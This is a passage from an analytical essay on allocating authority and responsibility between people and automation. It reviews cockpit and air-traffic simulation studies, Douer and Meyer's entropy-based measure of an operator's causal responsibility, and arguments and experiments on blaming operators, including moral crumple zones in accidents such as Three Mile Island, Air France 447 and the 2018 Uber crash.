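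- In the mostly automated cockpit, the pilot received the instructions and programmed them into the flight computer.
- In the mixed cockpit, the flight computer followed the route, while the pilot set the autopilot's targets for altitude and speed.
- In the mostly manual cockpit, the pilot set all the targets, including the heading, and the autopilot carried them out.

In one of the ten scenarios, the approach was normal. In the other nine, the controller was late in clearing the aircraft to descend, the controller changed its route, or there was an unexpected tailwind, with three versions of each disruption. The modelled pilot worked in one of three styles. A "strategic" pilot monitored the flight to anticipate what was coming, a "tactical" pilot monitored at regular intervals, and an "opportunistic" pilot did only what was immediately necessary. The pilot could handle up to 3, 7 or 50 actions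 at once, and 50 was effectively no limit. Four cockpits, ten scenarios, three styles and three limits gave 360 flights.

The table lists the mismatches and the average number of pilot actions per flight. The averages come from the flights where the pilot had unlimited capacity, so they measure how much work each cockpit required rather than how much a real pilot would have done.

| Cockpit | Automation executes, pilot answers | Static measure | Mean pilot actions |
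|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Descent profile, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | Descent profile, waypoints | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 1 | 902 |
| Mostly manual | None | 0 | 773 |

The mixed cockpit had only one mismatch, but its pilot had the most work. The pilot had to operate the autopilot's controls almost as in the mostly manual cockpit, and also had to monitor the route as in the automated ones. The pilot's actions added up to an average of 2,396 seconds, compared with 1,607 in the highly automated cockpit. The approach took about 1,660 seconds, so the pilot of the mixed cockpit would have had to do almost one and a half things at once, on average.

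The mismatch count therefore covers only one source of work. It does not predict total workload, and Johnson did not intend it to. Replacing the highly automated cockpit with the mostly automated one removed a mismatch but saved the pilot no actions overall, because she stopped confirming the controller's instructions and started receiving them herself.

Johnson reported that the two automated cockpits required significantly fewer actions than the mixed one, but not significantly fewer than the mostly manual one. These significance tests deserve little weight because the variation between flights came from the scenarios and working styles the researchers had chosen, not from a sample of pilots. The variation was also very large, with a standard deviation of 661 actions in the mixed cockpit, mainly because strategic pilots monitored much more than opportunistic ones.

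### When the pilot stops monitoring

More mismatches led to more monitoring, as long as the pilot had time for it. When the number of actions reached the pilot's limit, this extra monitoring was among the first work she dropped. An opportunistic pilot dropped all of it, even with unlimited capacity. Johnson's report is inconsistent about tactical pilots. Its results section gives them the same amount of mismatch monitoring as strategic pilots, but a later discussion suggests only strategic pilots managed all of it.

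The simulated pilots stopped monitoring when they were busy because the team had given most monitoring a lower priority than other work, and had defined the opportunistic style as one with hardly any monitoring. Both assumptions are plausible, but a model with different priorities would give different results.

The pilot was just as responsible for the waypoints after she stopped monitoring, although she no longer knew what the automation was doing with them. The dynamic measure can therefore be misleading if it records only the monitoring she performs. It falls to zero both when nobody needs to monitor and when somebody needs to but has no time.

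Comparing the monitoring a cockpit requires with the monitoring the pilot performs would solve this problem. Suppose a design requires 100 checks during an approach. A pilot with spare capacity makes all 100, and an overloaded pilot makes 30. The 70 missed checks are a better warning than either total because they show how much of the required monitoring she has no time to do.

### The certified autopilot

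The count of zero for the mostly manual cockpit is surprising, because its autopilot still controls heading, airspeed and vertical speed, as it does in the other three cockpits. Johnson left these functions out of the count by assuming that regulators have certified the autopilot for them, so that it "may be considered as having both responsibility and authority".

Without this assumption, each cockpit has three more mismatches:

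| Cockpit | Autopilot responsible for basic control | Pilot responsible for basic control |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 6 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 3 |

The assumption does not change the order of the cockpits or the differences between their mismatch counts. A designer who only wants to know which of two cockpits has more mismatches can therefore ignore it, but it matters a great deal to anyone claiming that a cockpit has none.

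The assumption is hard to accept if responsibility means being answerable. US law holds the pilot in command responsible, with no exception for the autopilot, and certifying a machine does not make it answerable. Ijtsma and colleagues define responsibility as accountability "in an organizational, regulatory and legal sense". Under that definition, the pilot should have all three extra mismatches. Johnson's own example of a mismatch concerns control of the airspeed.

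A defender could reply that the measure is about monitoring rather than blame. Certification gives the pilot good reason to trust the autopilot to hold a speed, so she does not need to check it as closely as a route she may have typed in wrongly. This is sensible, but it makes the mismatch depend on the automation's reliability, which a table of who is responsible for what does not include. The modelled pilots also did check the autopilot's work, monitoring the heading and the descent speed in all four cockpits, but the team classified this as other monitoring.

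The assumption also affects the dynamic measure. Descent speed was one of the few things that opportunistic pilots continued to monitor. If the pilot is responsible for what the autopilot does with the speed, this counts as monitoring due to a mismatch, so opportunistic pilots did not drop all such monitoring.

A designer can reduce the static measure just by changing a label. For example, declaring the autopilot responsible removes three mismatches, but it doesn't change the controls or the pilot's position in court or in an emergency.

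### Fewer mismatches, other problems

In *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh present mismatches as one of eight issues to measure when assessing a design. The others are workload, the stability of the work environment, the coherence of each agent's set of tasks, interruptions by the automation, conditions that the automation cannot handle, limits on people's freedom to adapt, and mission performance. They warn that improving one may worsen another.

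Johnson's results contain several such conflicts. The mostly manual cockpit had the fewest mismatches, but its automation interrupted the pilot during a checklist or briefing about once per flight, compared with about once in five flights in the two automated cockpits. The automated cockpits also broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions in a tailwind, because the flight computer constantly adjusted the descent.

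When the controller gave a late clearance to descend, the more manual cockpits did better. The flight computer limited how steeply the aircraft could descend, and the researchers assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit, so she missed altitude restrictions that the aircraft could have met. In the automated cockpits, a strategic pilot broke fewer restrictions because she slowed early while waiting for the clearance.

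These flights come closest to the problem the rule addresses. The pilot was responsible for meeting the restrictions and was allowed to change the limit, but did not know the limit mattered. Yet the static measure depends only on the assignments, so for each cockpit it was the same in this scenario as in a normal approach.

### Dividing the work between air and ground

Mismatches can also arise between people. Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in two streams that had to merge. The agents were the three flight crews and one air traffic controller. In some runs, one crew asked to land first, for instance because it was carrying a patient, and the other two had to make room.

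The researchers divided the work into eight blocks and defined five ways of sharing them. In the first, the controller had all eight. In the second, the crews had three: steering, controlling the descent, and managing the aircraft's configuration, such as its flaps. The third also gave the crews speed control, and the fourth added route planning. In the fifth, the crews had all eight blocks, including planning the descent and speed and managing unusual situations.

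The same five divisions applied separately to authority and to responsibility, which gave 25 combinations. As each division includes all the crew blocks of the one before, the number of mismatched blocks is simply the difference between the number that the crews execute and the number that they answer for:

| Blocks the crews execute | Crews answer for 0 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 | For 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
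| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Only the five combinations on the diagonal have no mismatches. Below the diagonal, the crews do work that the controller is responsible for, so the controller has to monitor them. Above it, the crews have to monitor the controller.

The number of mismatches alone does not show who has to monitor whom. In one of the two corners with eight mismatches, a single controller is responsible for everything that three crews do. In the other, each crew is responsible for the controller's decisions about its aircraft, and those decisions also depend on the other two aircraft.

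A discrepancy in the paper shows why the direction of a mismatch matters. The text describes a graph of the controller's work when the crews execute four blocks and answer for three, but the graph's caption reverses these numbers. Either way, there is one mismatch, in speed control. But the researchers report three periods of heavy monitoring by the controller, who has something to monitor only if the crews control the speed and the controller answers for it. The text is therefore probably right.

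Giving the crews more authority increased their ordinary work and reduced the controller's. But with monitoring included, the total demand on each agent depended more on responsibility than on authority. A designer who looks only at who performs each task will therefore underestimate some people's work.

It is less clear why responsibility should matter more than authority. In the simulation, the responsible agent monitors every action that someone else executes. If each action needs one act of monitoring, an agent's total number of tasks is the number of actions that it executes, is responsible for, or both. That total stays the same if authority and responsibility are swapped, so a crew that executes everything has as many tasks as a crew that monitors everything. The difference must come from details of the model, which Ijtsma and colleagues do not explain. Their result is good evidence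 that responsibility affects workload, but weaker evidence that it generally has a larger effect than authority.

The researchers also counted how often one agent needed information that another had set. Sharing the tasks roughly equally between the crews and the controller required a lot of communication, because each side often needed the other's results. Even more was required when one agent did a task and another was responsible for it, because the responsible agent needed information to monitor the work. Communication was lowest when a single agent did every task and was responsible for all of them.

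### What the counts leave out

The agents in the air-ground study performed every action immediately and without mistakes, and their monitoring was also perfect. Johnson's pilot could become overloaded but never forgot a task after an interruption.

Modeling agents as perfect is useful early in design because a plan that is too demanding for a crew that never hesitates or makes a mistake will also be too demanding for a real one. However, a plan that works for perfect agents may still be beyond human ones.

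Modelling the agents as perfect also makes monitoring look useless. People monitor automation in case it goes wrong, but the modelled automation never does, so each check adds workload without preventing an accident. A designer who compared allocations only on these results would favour the one with the least monitoring, even if the checks it left out were the crew's only chance of catching a fault.

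The counts are also unweighted, so managing an emergency and managing the flaps count as one block each in the air-ground study. The number of mismatches depends on how finely the modeller divides the work. If Johnson's team had split the waypoint function into entering the route and following it, the pilot of the mixed cockpit might have had two mismatches instead of one. Comparisons between designs are more reliable than single totals, provided all the designs use the same list of functions.

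The most serious omission from the mismatch measures is ability. WMC records who is responsible and who acts, but the measures do not show whether the responsible agent could notice a mistake and correct it in time. MCAS, for example, would count as one mismatch both before and after Boeing's redesign, although the redesign made pilots much better able to counter it. A count of actions also does not show how much the person's actions affect the outcome. Other researchers use entropy to measure this.

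The comparison with human behaviour is also limited. Johnson considered the mismatch measures validated because they rose with the level of automation, as earlier research on function allocation had suggested. But the team had built the extra monitoring into the model, so the results were bound to show it. Some other parts had independent support. The simulated autoflight system came from earlier studies with human participants, and the finding that pilots could predict their work better in the more manual cockpits agreed with a 2007 study by Miller and Parasuraman.

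Johnson left comparing the model with pilots in realistic simulators, or with real operations, to future work. This would be feasible because Pritchett, Kim and Feigh designed their measures for observations of people as well as for models. Researchers could use eye tracking to record how often pilots check the waypoints while flying each of the four cockpits. The model predicts that pilots will check more if the automation manages the route. Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests that many will check less than they should.

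### Later uses

Researchers have since used similar models to choose allocations as well as assess them. Bhattacharyya and Pritchett (2016), in *Synthesis of allocations of authority in air traffic concepts of operation*, represented an air traffic plan as a network of actions and used optimization to decide who should have authority over each action. Byeon, Choi and Hwang (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation*, also combined optimization with computational models of work, for teams of people and autonomous systems.

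In *Demonstration of the "work Models that Compute" Simulation Framework*, Ijtsma, Ma and colleagues (2018) also describe the use of WMC beyond aviation, for spacecraft operations and for teams of people and robots. They added the robots' movements, failures and required physical resources to the framework. Modelling failures is important because monitoring then has failures to detect.

*Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams* (2025) takes a different approach to simulation, representing each team member as a token that moves through a sequence of tasks. The model predicts how long a team will take to finish a cooperative game and how likely it is to succeed. Authority relationships are among the planned extensions.

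*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) comes closer to including ability. The framework, revised in November 2026, records whether each agent is capable of a function, permitted to perform it and accountable for its outcome. IJtsma and Hargis demonstrated it with a robot driving through debris in a nuclear plant after an earthquake, while a remote operator helped it locate obstacles and plan its path.

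They first analysed how closely the tasks depended on one another. The operator and robot would need to coordinate most if the operator only planned the path while the robot located obstacles and worked out its own position. They would need to coordinate less if the operator did all three tasks, or everything except the path planning. As in the mixed cockpit, splitting closely related tasks between two agents created extra work.

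IJtsma and Hargis then ran 135 simulations, pairing each of nine look-ahead distances for the operator and robot with each of 15 limits on how old the planned path could be before someone had to update it. If the path was too old for the distance they could see, the robot drove into the debris. Looking further ahead allowed less frequent updates and so required less communication.

This analysis can reveal a lack of ability that a mismatch count would miss. The operator and robot performed every action instantly and perfectly, so if the robot still hit the debris, no amount of skill would have helped an operator who received information that late. A designer who held the operator responsible for the collision would be assigning responsibility to someone who lacked the ability to prevent it.

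The demonstration did not include that last step. IJtsma and Hargis defined the roles of operator and robot by capability and authority, and did not vary who was responsible. They present the framework as a tool for exploring designs rather than predicting behaviour. They leave to future research whether designers who use it produce better systems.

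## Measuring how much the operator contributes to the outcome

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to estimate how much a person's decisions affect the outcome, which mismatch counts don't measure. They call the result causal responsibility and express it as a share between 0 and 1.

### Entropy and the formula

The model uses entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is:

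*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Suppose an operator accepts or rejects each item on a production line, and a detector sounds an alarm when it classifies an item as defective. Let *X* be her decision and *Y* the detector's output. *H*(*X*) is an onlooker's uncertainty about her decision before learning what the detector indicated, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Her share is:

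share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about her decision and the detector's output taken together. The share is 0 when the detector's output completely determines what she does and 1 when her decisions are independent of it.

The general version of the formula replaces her decision with the final outcome, and *Y* with everything the automation measured, inferred and chose. In this example, it gives the same result because her decision alone determines whether the item is accepted.

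### A weak detector and a strong one

This example uses the settings from Douer and Meyer's experiments. Forty percent of the items are defective. The operator judges each item by the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items have taller rectangles on average, but the heights overlap, so alone she would catch 69% of the defective items and wrongly reject 31% of the intact ones. The weak detector is exactly as good as she is but uses different evidence. The operator gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for rejecting an intact item and loses two for accepting a defective one.

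An ideal operator combines the alarm with what she sees so as to get the highest expected score:

| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items that set off the alarm | 69% | 87% |
| Intact items that set off the alarm | 31% | 13% |
| Items she rejects after an alarm | 79% | 98% |
| Items she rejects without an alarm | 16% | 1.3% |
| *H*(*X*) | 0.993 bits | 0.984 bits |
| *H*(*X*\|*Y*) | 0.684 bits | 0.116 bits |
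| Her share | 69% | 12% |

The weak detector sounds an alarm for 46% of items. Her decision has an entropy of 0.740 bits after an alarm and 0.636 bits without one, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.740 + 0.54 × 0.636 = 0.684 bits. Dividing by 0.993 gives 69%.

The operator makes the final decision about every item with either detector, but the better the detector, the more often her best decision is to follow it. She overrules the weak detector on about 18% of items and the strong one on fewer than 2%. When the strong detector sounds an alarm, the item is defective 82% of the time, so accepting it makes sense only if she sees a very short rectangle.

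Douer and Meyer proved that the ideal operator's share always falls as the machine becomes better at telling the two kinds of item apart, and rises as she becomes better at it. They also found that, ignoring the time she needs to respond, her share can be the same whether the machine waits for her approval or acts unless she objects. Only the first arrangement satisfies the maxim of final human authority, but it may give her no more influence than the second.

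### What people did and what they believed

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students who played this quality inspector. The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 30. Each participant made 100 decisions with each of two detectors, and the researchers analysed the last 50. They calculated each person's actual share from these decisions and asked participants to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

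They later repeated two of the conditions with 30 pairs of students (*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 2020). One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched.

| Experiment | Person's own ability | Detector | Model's share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Poor | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
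| First | Poor | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Good | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Poor | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Poor | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| Pairs | Poor | Weak | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| Pairs | Poor | Strong | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

The overcautious detector could distinguish intact from defective items as well as the other strong one, but its designers had set it to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms. It flagged 65% of intact items, so only about half of its alarms were correct. People relied on it much less despite its superior ability, as the model had predicted.

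Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, the model's predicted shares and the average measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. Even with a correlation this high, the predicted and measured values can differ widely. People with poor ability and a well-set strong detector had about four times the predicted share, because they overestimated themselves and overruled the detector too often.

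The students' extra influence lowered accuracy. The averages from the pairs experiment imply that students using the strong detector classified about 81% of items correctly, whereas the detector alone would have classified 87% correctly.

Participants' ratings of their own contributions followed the same pattern as their measured shares. Douer and Meyer concluded that participants judged their contributions quite accurately, but the researchers rescaled both measures before comparing them, and a rating of 2.5 out of 7 has no known percentage equivalent. Participants also seem to have based their ratings more on how good they thought the detector was than on how much they had contributed.

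In the pairs experiment, observers rated the other student's contribution at 4.2 with the weak detector and 3.1 with the strong one. The students making the decisions rated their own contribution at 4.5 and 2.5, a bigger difference. Douer and Meyer think that observers gave too little weight to the quality of the detector. Overall, however, the observers' ratings were not significantly higher than the decision makers' own.

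### The dairy operator

The gap was much larger in a real control room. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and an operator who acts on the alarm ruins that milk.

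There are roughly 3,900 true alarms for each false one. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes there is still milk inside, the alarm is right 99.8% of the time. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels and checking an empty one costs 750, so for an operator who doubts the alarm, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for obeying it and about 748 for checking. The ideal operator always obeys, so their share is zero.

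The researchers asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control room operator among them assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, chief financial officer and production worker considered him fully or almost fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted a true alarm and checked the container, which delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five approved of his decision, but three still held him responsible for the delay. An operator in this factory could therefore expect blame whether he trusted the alarm or doubted it, much like the technicians in Woods's double bind.

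Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal. The managers may also have had a better case than the score of zero suggests. In the first scenario, the shift supervisor had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. Someone who knew this might well have put the chance of a false alarm above about 13%, the level above which checking is worthwhile. The supervisor complained that the operator had not called him to ask.

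### Comparing responsibility with influence

Under the rule, responsibility should not exceed actual control, but actual control is hard to observe when a person and a machine contribute to the same decision. Designers can use ResQu to estimate that control and compare it with the responsibility they plan to assign. If a dairy's managers plan to hold an operator fully responsible for flushing decisions that the sensor almost always determines, they can find the mismatch before any milk is lost.

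Douer and Meyer point out that even without a double bind, a person can have less influence than her duties require. She may have full authority but rarely be able to improve on what the machine would do, like a driver in fog who depends on the car's sensors.

This can happen wherever a law requires a human decision-maker. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by adding an employee, but Douer and Meyer expect her to contribute minimally to the outcome if she relies on the same system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can shape a person's judgment by changing what she pays attention to and how confident she is.

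Encouraging the operator to overrule the machine more often would raise her share, but the experiments suggest it could lead to worse decisions. It would be better to give her useful information the machine lacks, such as a record of when each container was last filled. If that is impossible, the employer can reduce her responsibility.

### What the average misses

An operator with a low average share can still, on rare occasions, make a decisive choice. For example, a dairy operator who somehow recognized every false alarm and obeyed every true one would save a container of milk every month, but his share would be only about 0.2% if the sensor indicated "empty" and "not empty" equally often. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their measure is an average and cannot be used to judge a single event.

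Agreement with the machine also lowers the operator's share. A supervisor who examines every item herself and correctly reaches the same answers as an accurate detector scores almost zero, just like one who copies the detector without looking. This is because the formula counts only her *unique* contribution, which excludes work the detector duplicates. Unlike the supervisor who copies, though, she could take over if the detector broke down.

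A high share is not enough to show that an operator had meaningful control. An operator who ignores the detector and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because her decisions are independent of its output. She has a great deal of influence but hardly any control as the 2012 group defines it, since she isn't steering the outcome towards what she prefers.

Other measures use counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. One that Douer and Meyer discuss gives a person a 1/(*N* + 1) share of responsibility, where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made her action decisive. Suppose a driver and her car both brake for a cyclist, and either would have been enough. Her braking would have been decisive if the car had not braked, so *N* is 1 and her share is one half. Douer and Meyer considered this measure less useful for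 design because it applies to a known set of actions, and designers must consider many possible future events. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) combines counterfactuals with structural causal models, which represent causal relationships as equations.

ResQu also assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, so learning and fatigue can make the result unreliable. It does not account for how long a decision takes.

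### Judging a single event

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses the problem of averages with two measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities she should have reached using all the evidence with those she would have reached from the machine's evidence alone, and from her own alone. The closer the combined probabilities are to those from her own evidence, the larger her share. If both sources give exactly the same probabilities, her share is one half, so a supervisor who agrees with the machine no longer scores zero.

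The other measure estimates how reasonable her choice was. If *U* is the expected benefit of an option, given everything she knew, then:

reasonableness = *e*^*U*(chosen option) / *e*^*U*(best option)

In the paper's example, an alarm indicates a problem, but the operator's observation strongly suggests that there is none. The probability of a problem is 72% given the alarm alone, 1% given her observation alone and 8% given both. She ignores the alarm, the problem turns out to be real, and she loses 20 points. She contributed 79% of the information behind this outcome, but her choice scores the maximum of 1 for reasonableness because ignoring the alarm had the higher expected benefit.

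The reasonableness score has a technical weakness because it depends on the unit of measurement. An option that is one dollar worse than the best one scores 0.37 if benefits are measured in dollars, but almost 0 if they are measured in cents. In most of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the score was close to 0 or 1. The score is safer for identifying the best choice than for grading the others.

Investigators would also need to know how reliable the machine was and what the person had observed. Douer and Meyer suggest applying the measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorized trading in 2011 after failing to act on an internal warning. An investigator would have to estimate how often such warnings were false and how well employees could detect fraud without them.

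Douer and Meyer offer their numbers as an aid to legal and ethical judgment, but blaming a person requires an argument beyond her causal share in the outcome. Both 2023 measures take what the person knew as given. If a driver was reading messages and never saw the cyclist, her failure to brake could count as entirely reasonable. To blame her, one would have to show that she should have been watching the road and was able to.

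## May responsibility exceed control?

The case for sparing a driver who could not have braked in time is an argument about fairness:

1. Blaming a person for an outcome is fair only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. An operator who lacked the ability, authority or control to change the outcome had no such opportunity.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to blame her for the outcome.

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) adds that convicting a driver can defame her. A court that convicts her of causing a death through inattention tells the public that she could have prevented it, which is false if she never had a real chance to. The paper considers this defamation especially serious because it carries the authority of the state.

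Criminal law partly follows the same reasoning. Hart observed in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that all advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on certain mental conditions. Someone who was unconscious, or mistaken about what her movements would do, may therefore have an excuse.

### Luck and negligence

Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck challenges the idea that blame should depend only on what people control. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss two of Nagel's cases. In one, a careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind parked cars. In the other, the driver is speeding and could have stopped if he had been going at a sensible speed. Nagel thought the careful driver would feel terrible but would have no reason to reproach himself. The speeding driver deserves much more blame than he would if the street had been empty, although he had no control over whether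 a child ran out.

Nagel's view therefore affects how much blame an operator deserves for a small fault, but it does not justify blaming an operator who did nothing wrong. Suppose two drivers each look at a shop window for two seconds, and only one of their cars pulls out towards a cyclist in that time. Nagel would blame the driver of that car much more, while someone who rejects moral luck would blame both drivers equally.

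Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject moral luck. They argue that no driver is entirely faultless, because all drivers knowingly put others at risk. If the slightest fault were enough for luck to matter, every driver who killed someone would deserve heavy blame, however carefully they drove, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider absurd. A defender of moral luck could reply that luck matters less when the fault is smaller. If blame were fault multiplied by harm, a driver with almost no fault would deserve little blame even for a death.

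Negligence raises a different difficulty, because negligent people often don't notice the danger and so may seem to have had no opportunity to avoid it. Hart thought that they often had one. In a passage quoted by Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, he points out that people constantly blame one another for "not stopping to think". Someone who could not have stopped to think is not responsible, but Hart saw no general reason to excuse someone who could have.

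The philosopher Joseph Raz used a different test, which Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me*. Raz held people responsible for whatever results from their rational powers, working well or badly, within their "domain of secure competence". An experienced driver who forgets to check her mirror is responsible because she can normally rely on herself to check it. His test might justify blaming her for a lapse she could not help at the time.

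If Bainbridge was right that even motivated people lose their vigilance after about half an hour, then watching a reliable machine for an hour is probably outside most people's secure competence. Raz's test could therefore excuse many people who supervise automation, even though it does not require that they had a fair opportunity to avoid the outcome.

### Operators who make themselves unable

The argument's second premise is too broad, because only a lack of ability always removes the opportunity to act. A driver who sees her car heading for a cyclist and does nothing is not influencing the car, so she has no control in the 2012 group's sense. But she could have taken control, so she had an opportunity to act. The mechanic who had no authority to skip a dangerous step in a procedure could also have skipped it, at some risk to himself.

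Even a lack of ability is a poor excuse if the person brought it on herself. A driver with half a second left cannot avoid a cyclist, but she may have so little time because she was reading a message, and she could have left the phone alone. The premise should therefore excuse only an operator who was unable to act and could not reasonably have kept or regained the ability.

With that change, the argument applies differently to different kinds of inattention. Almost any driver can leave a phone alone. A driver whose mind wanders after forty minutes on a quiet motorway has not chosen to stop paying attention, although she may have noticed she was getting tired and could have stopped for a rest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that drivers can be responsible for how alert they are, but doubt that people could supervise a very safe car effectively.

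According to German figures, about one injury accident occurs every 1.46 million kilometres. Someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year in a fully automated car with that accident rate would wait an average of 97 years for the accident she was supposed to prevent. Level 2 cars need help far more often, so supervising them is less hopeless.

A driver who trusted the system despite a warning is harder to judge. She knew that the car could make mistakes, and she could have left the system off. But a warning doesn't make anyone better at staying alert, and after weeks in which the car drove faultlessly, she may have learned to disregard it. If she could have watched the road and chose not to, the warning makes her more blameworthy. If hardly anyone could have stayed alert for that long, her only mistake was turning on a system that its maker intended her to use.

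In any of these cases, the driver's fault does not determine how much the carmaker is also to blame. A driver can deserve blame for reading a message without deserving all the blame for a collision that the car's software started.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator with little control can end up with most of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

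One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

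The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission identified systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without stall protection. One of the pilots then raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. Lowering the nose would have saved it, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do so.

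But the nose was so high at one point that the computer rejected the angle reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, as if he had made a mistake. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, which gave them little practice in manual flying. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

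Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets the standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover how well the pilot and autopilot work together, so if the autopilot hands over control as designed and the aircraft crashes, only the pilot seems to have failed.

The third case is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to recognize her correctly, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. The safety driver had been looking down just before the crash, and police believed she had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. An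 operator can therefore be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others.

The nearest human operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine released radiation but indicated that it had not. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients or their families sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests the technicians were not blamed because they had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them.

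Elish studied public perceptions rather than legal liability. She chose these cases to explain an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. Other researchers have extended the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments give better evidence of how people usually assign blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow the 2012 group's limit on responsibility. They recruited 250 people and analysed the answers of 238. Each person read one of five versions of a story in which a partially automated car suddenly signalled its driver to take over and then crashed. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention,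 looking for a podcast, reading the news, or letting her mind wander briefly or for longer.

Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame her less. Distracted drivers received about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. Participants assigned about as much responsibility to a driver whose mind had wandered as to one who had chosen to do something else. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below.

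People assigned only about 4 points more responsibility to a driver who seemed 50 points more able, with a margin of error from roughly 4 points less responsibility to 12 points more. So people may consider ability somewhat, but much less than the rule requires.

Beckers and colleagues concluded that participants' judgements conflicted with the rule. However, the driver in the stories had less ability because she was inattentive, which participants may have considered her own fault. Many wrote that she had chosen to use the system and had failed to supervise it. The researchers also deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense. Someone who answered "totally responsible" may have meant that supervising the car was the driver's job, and could still have thought that she was unable to prevent the crash.

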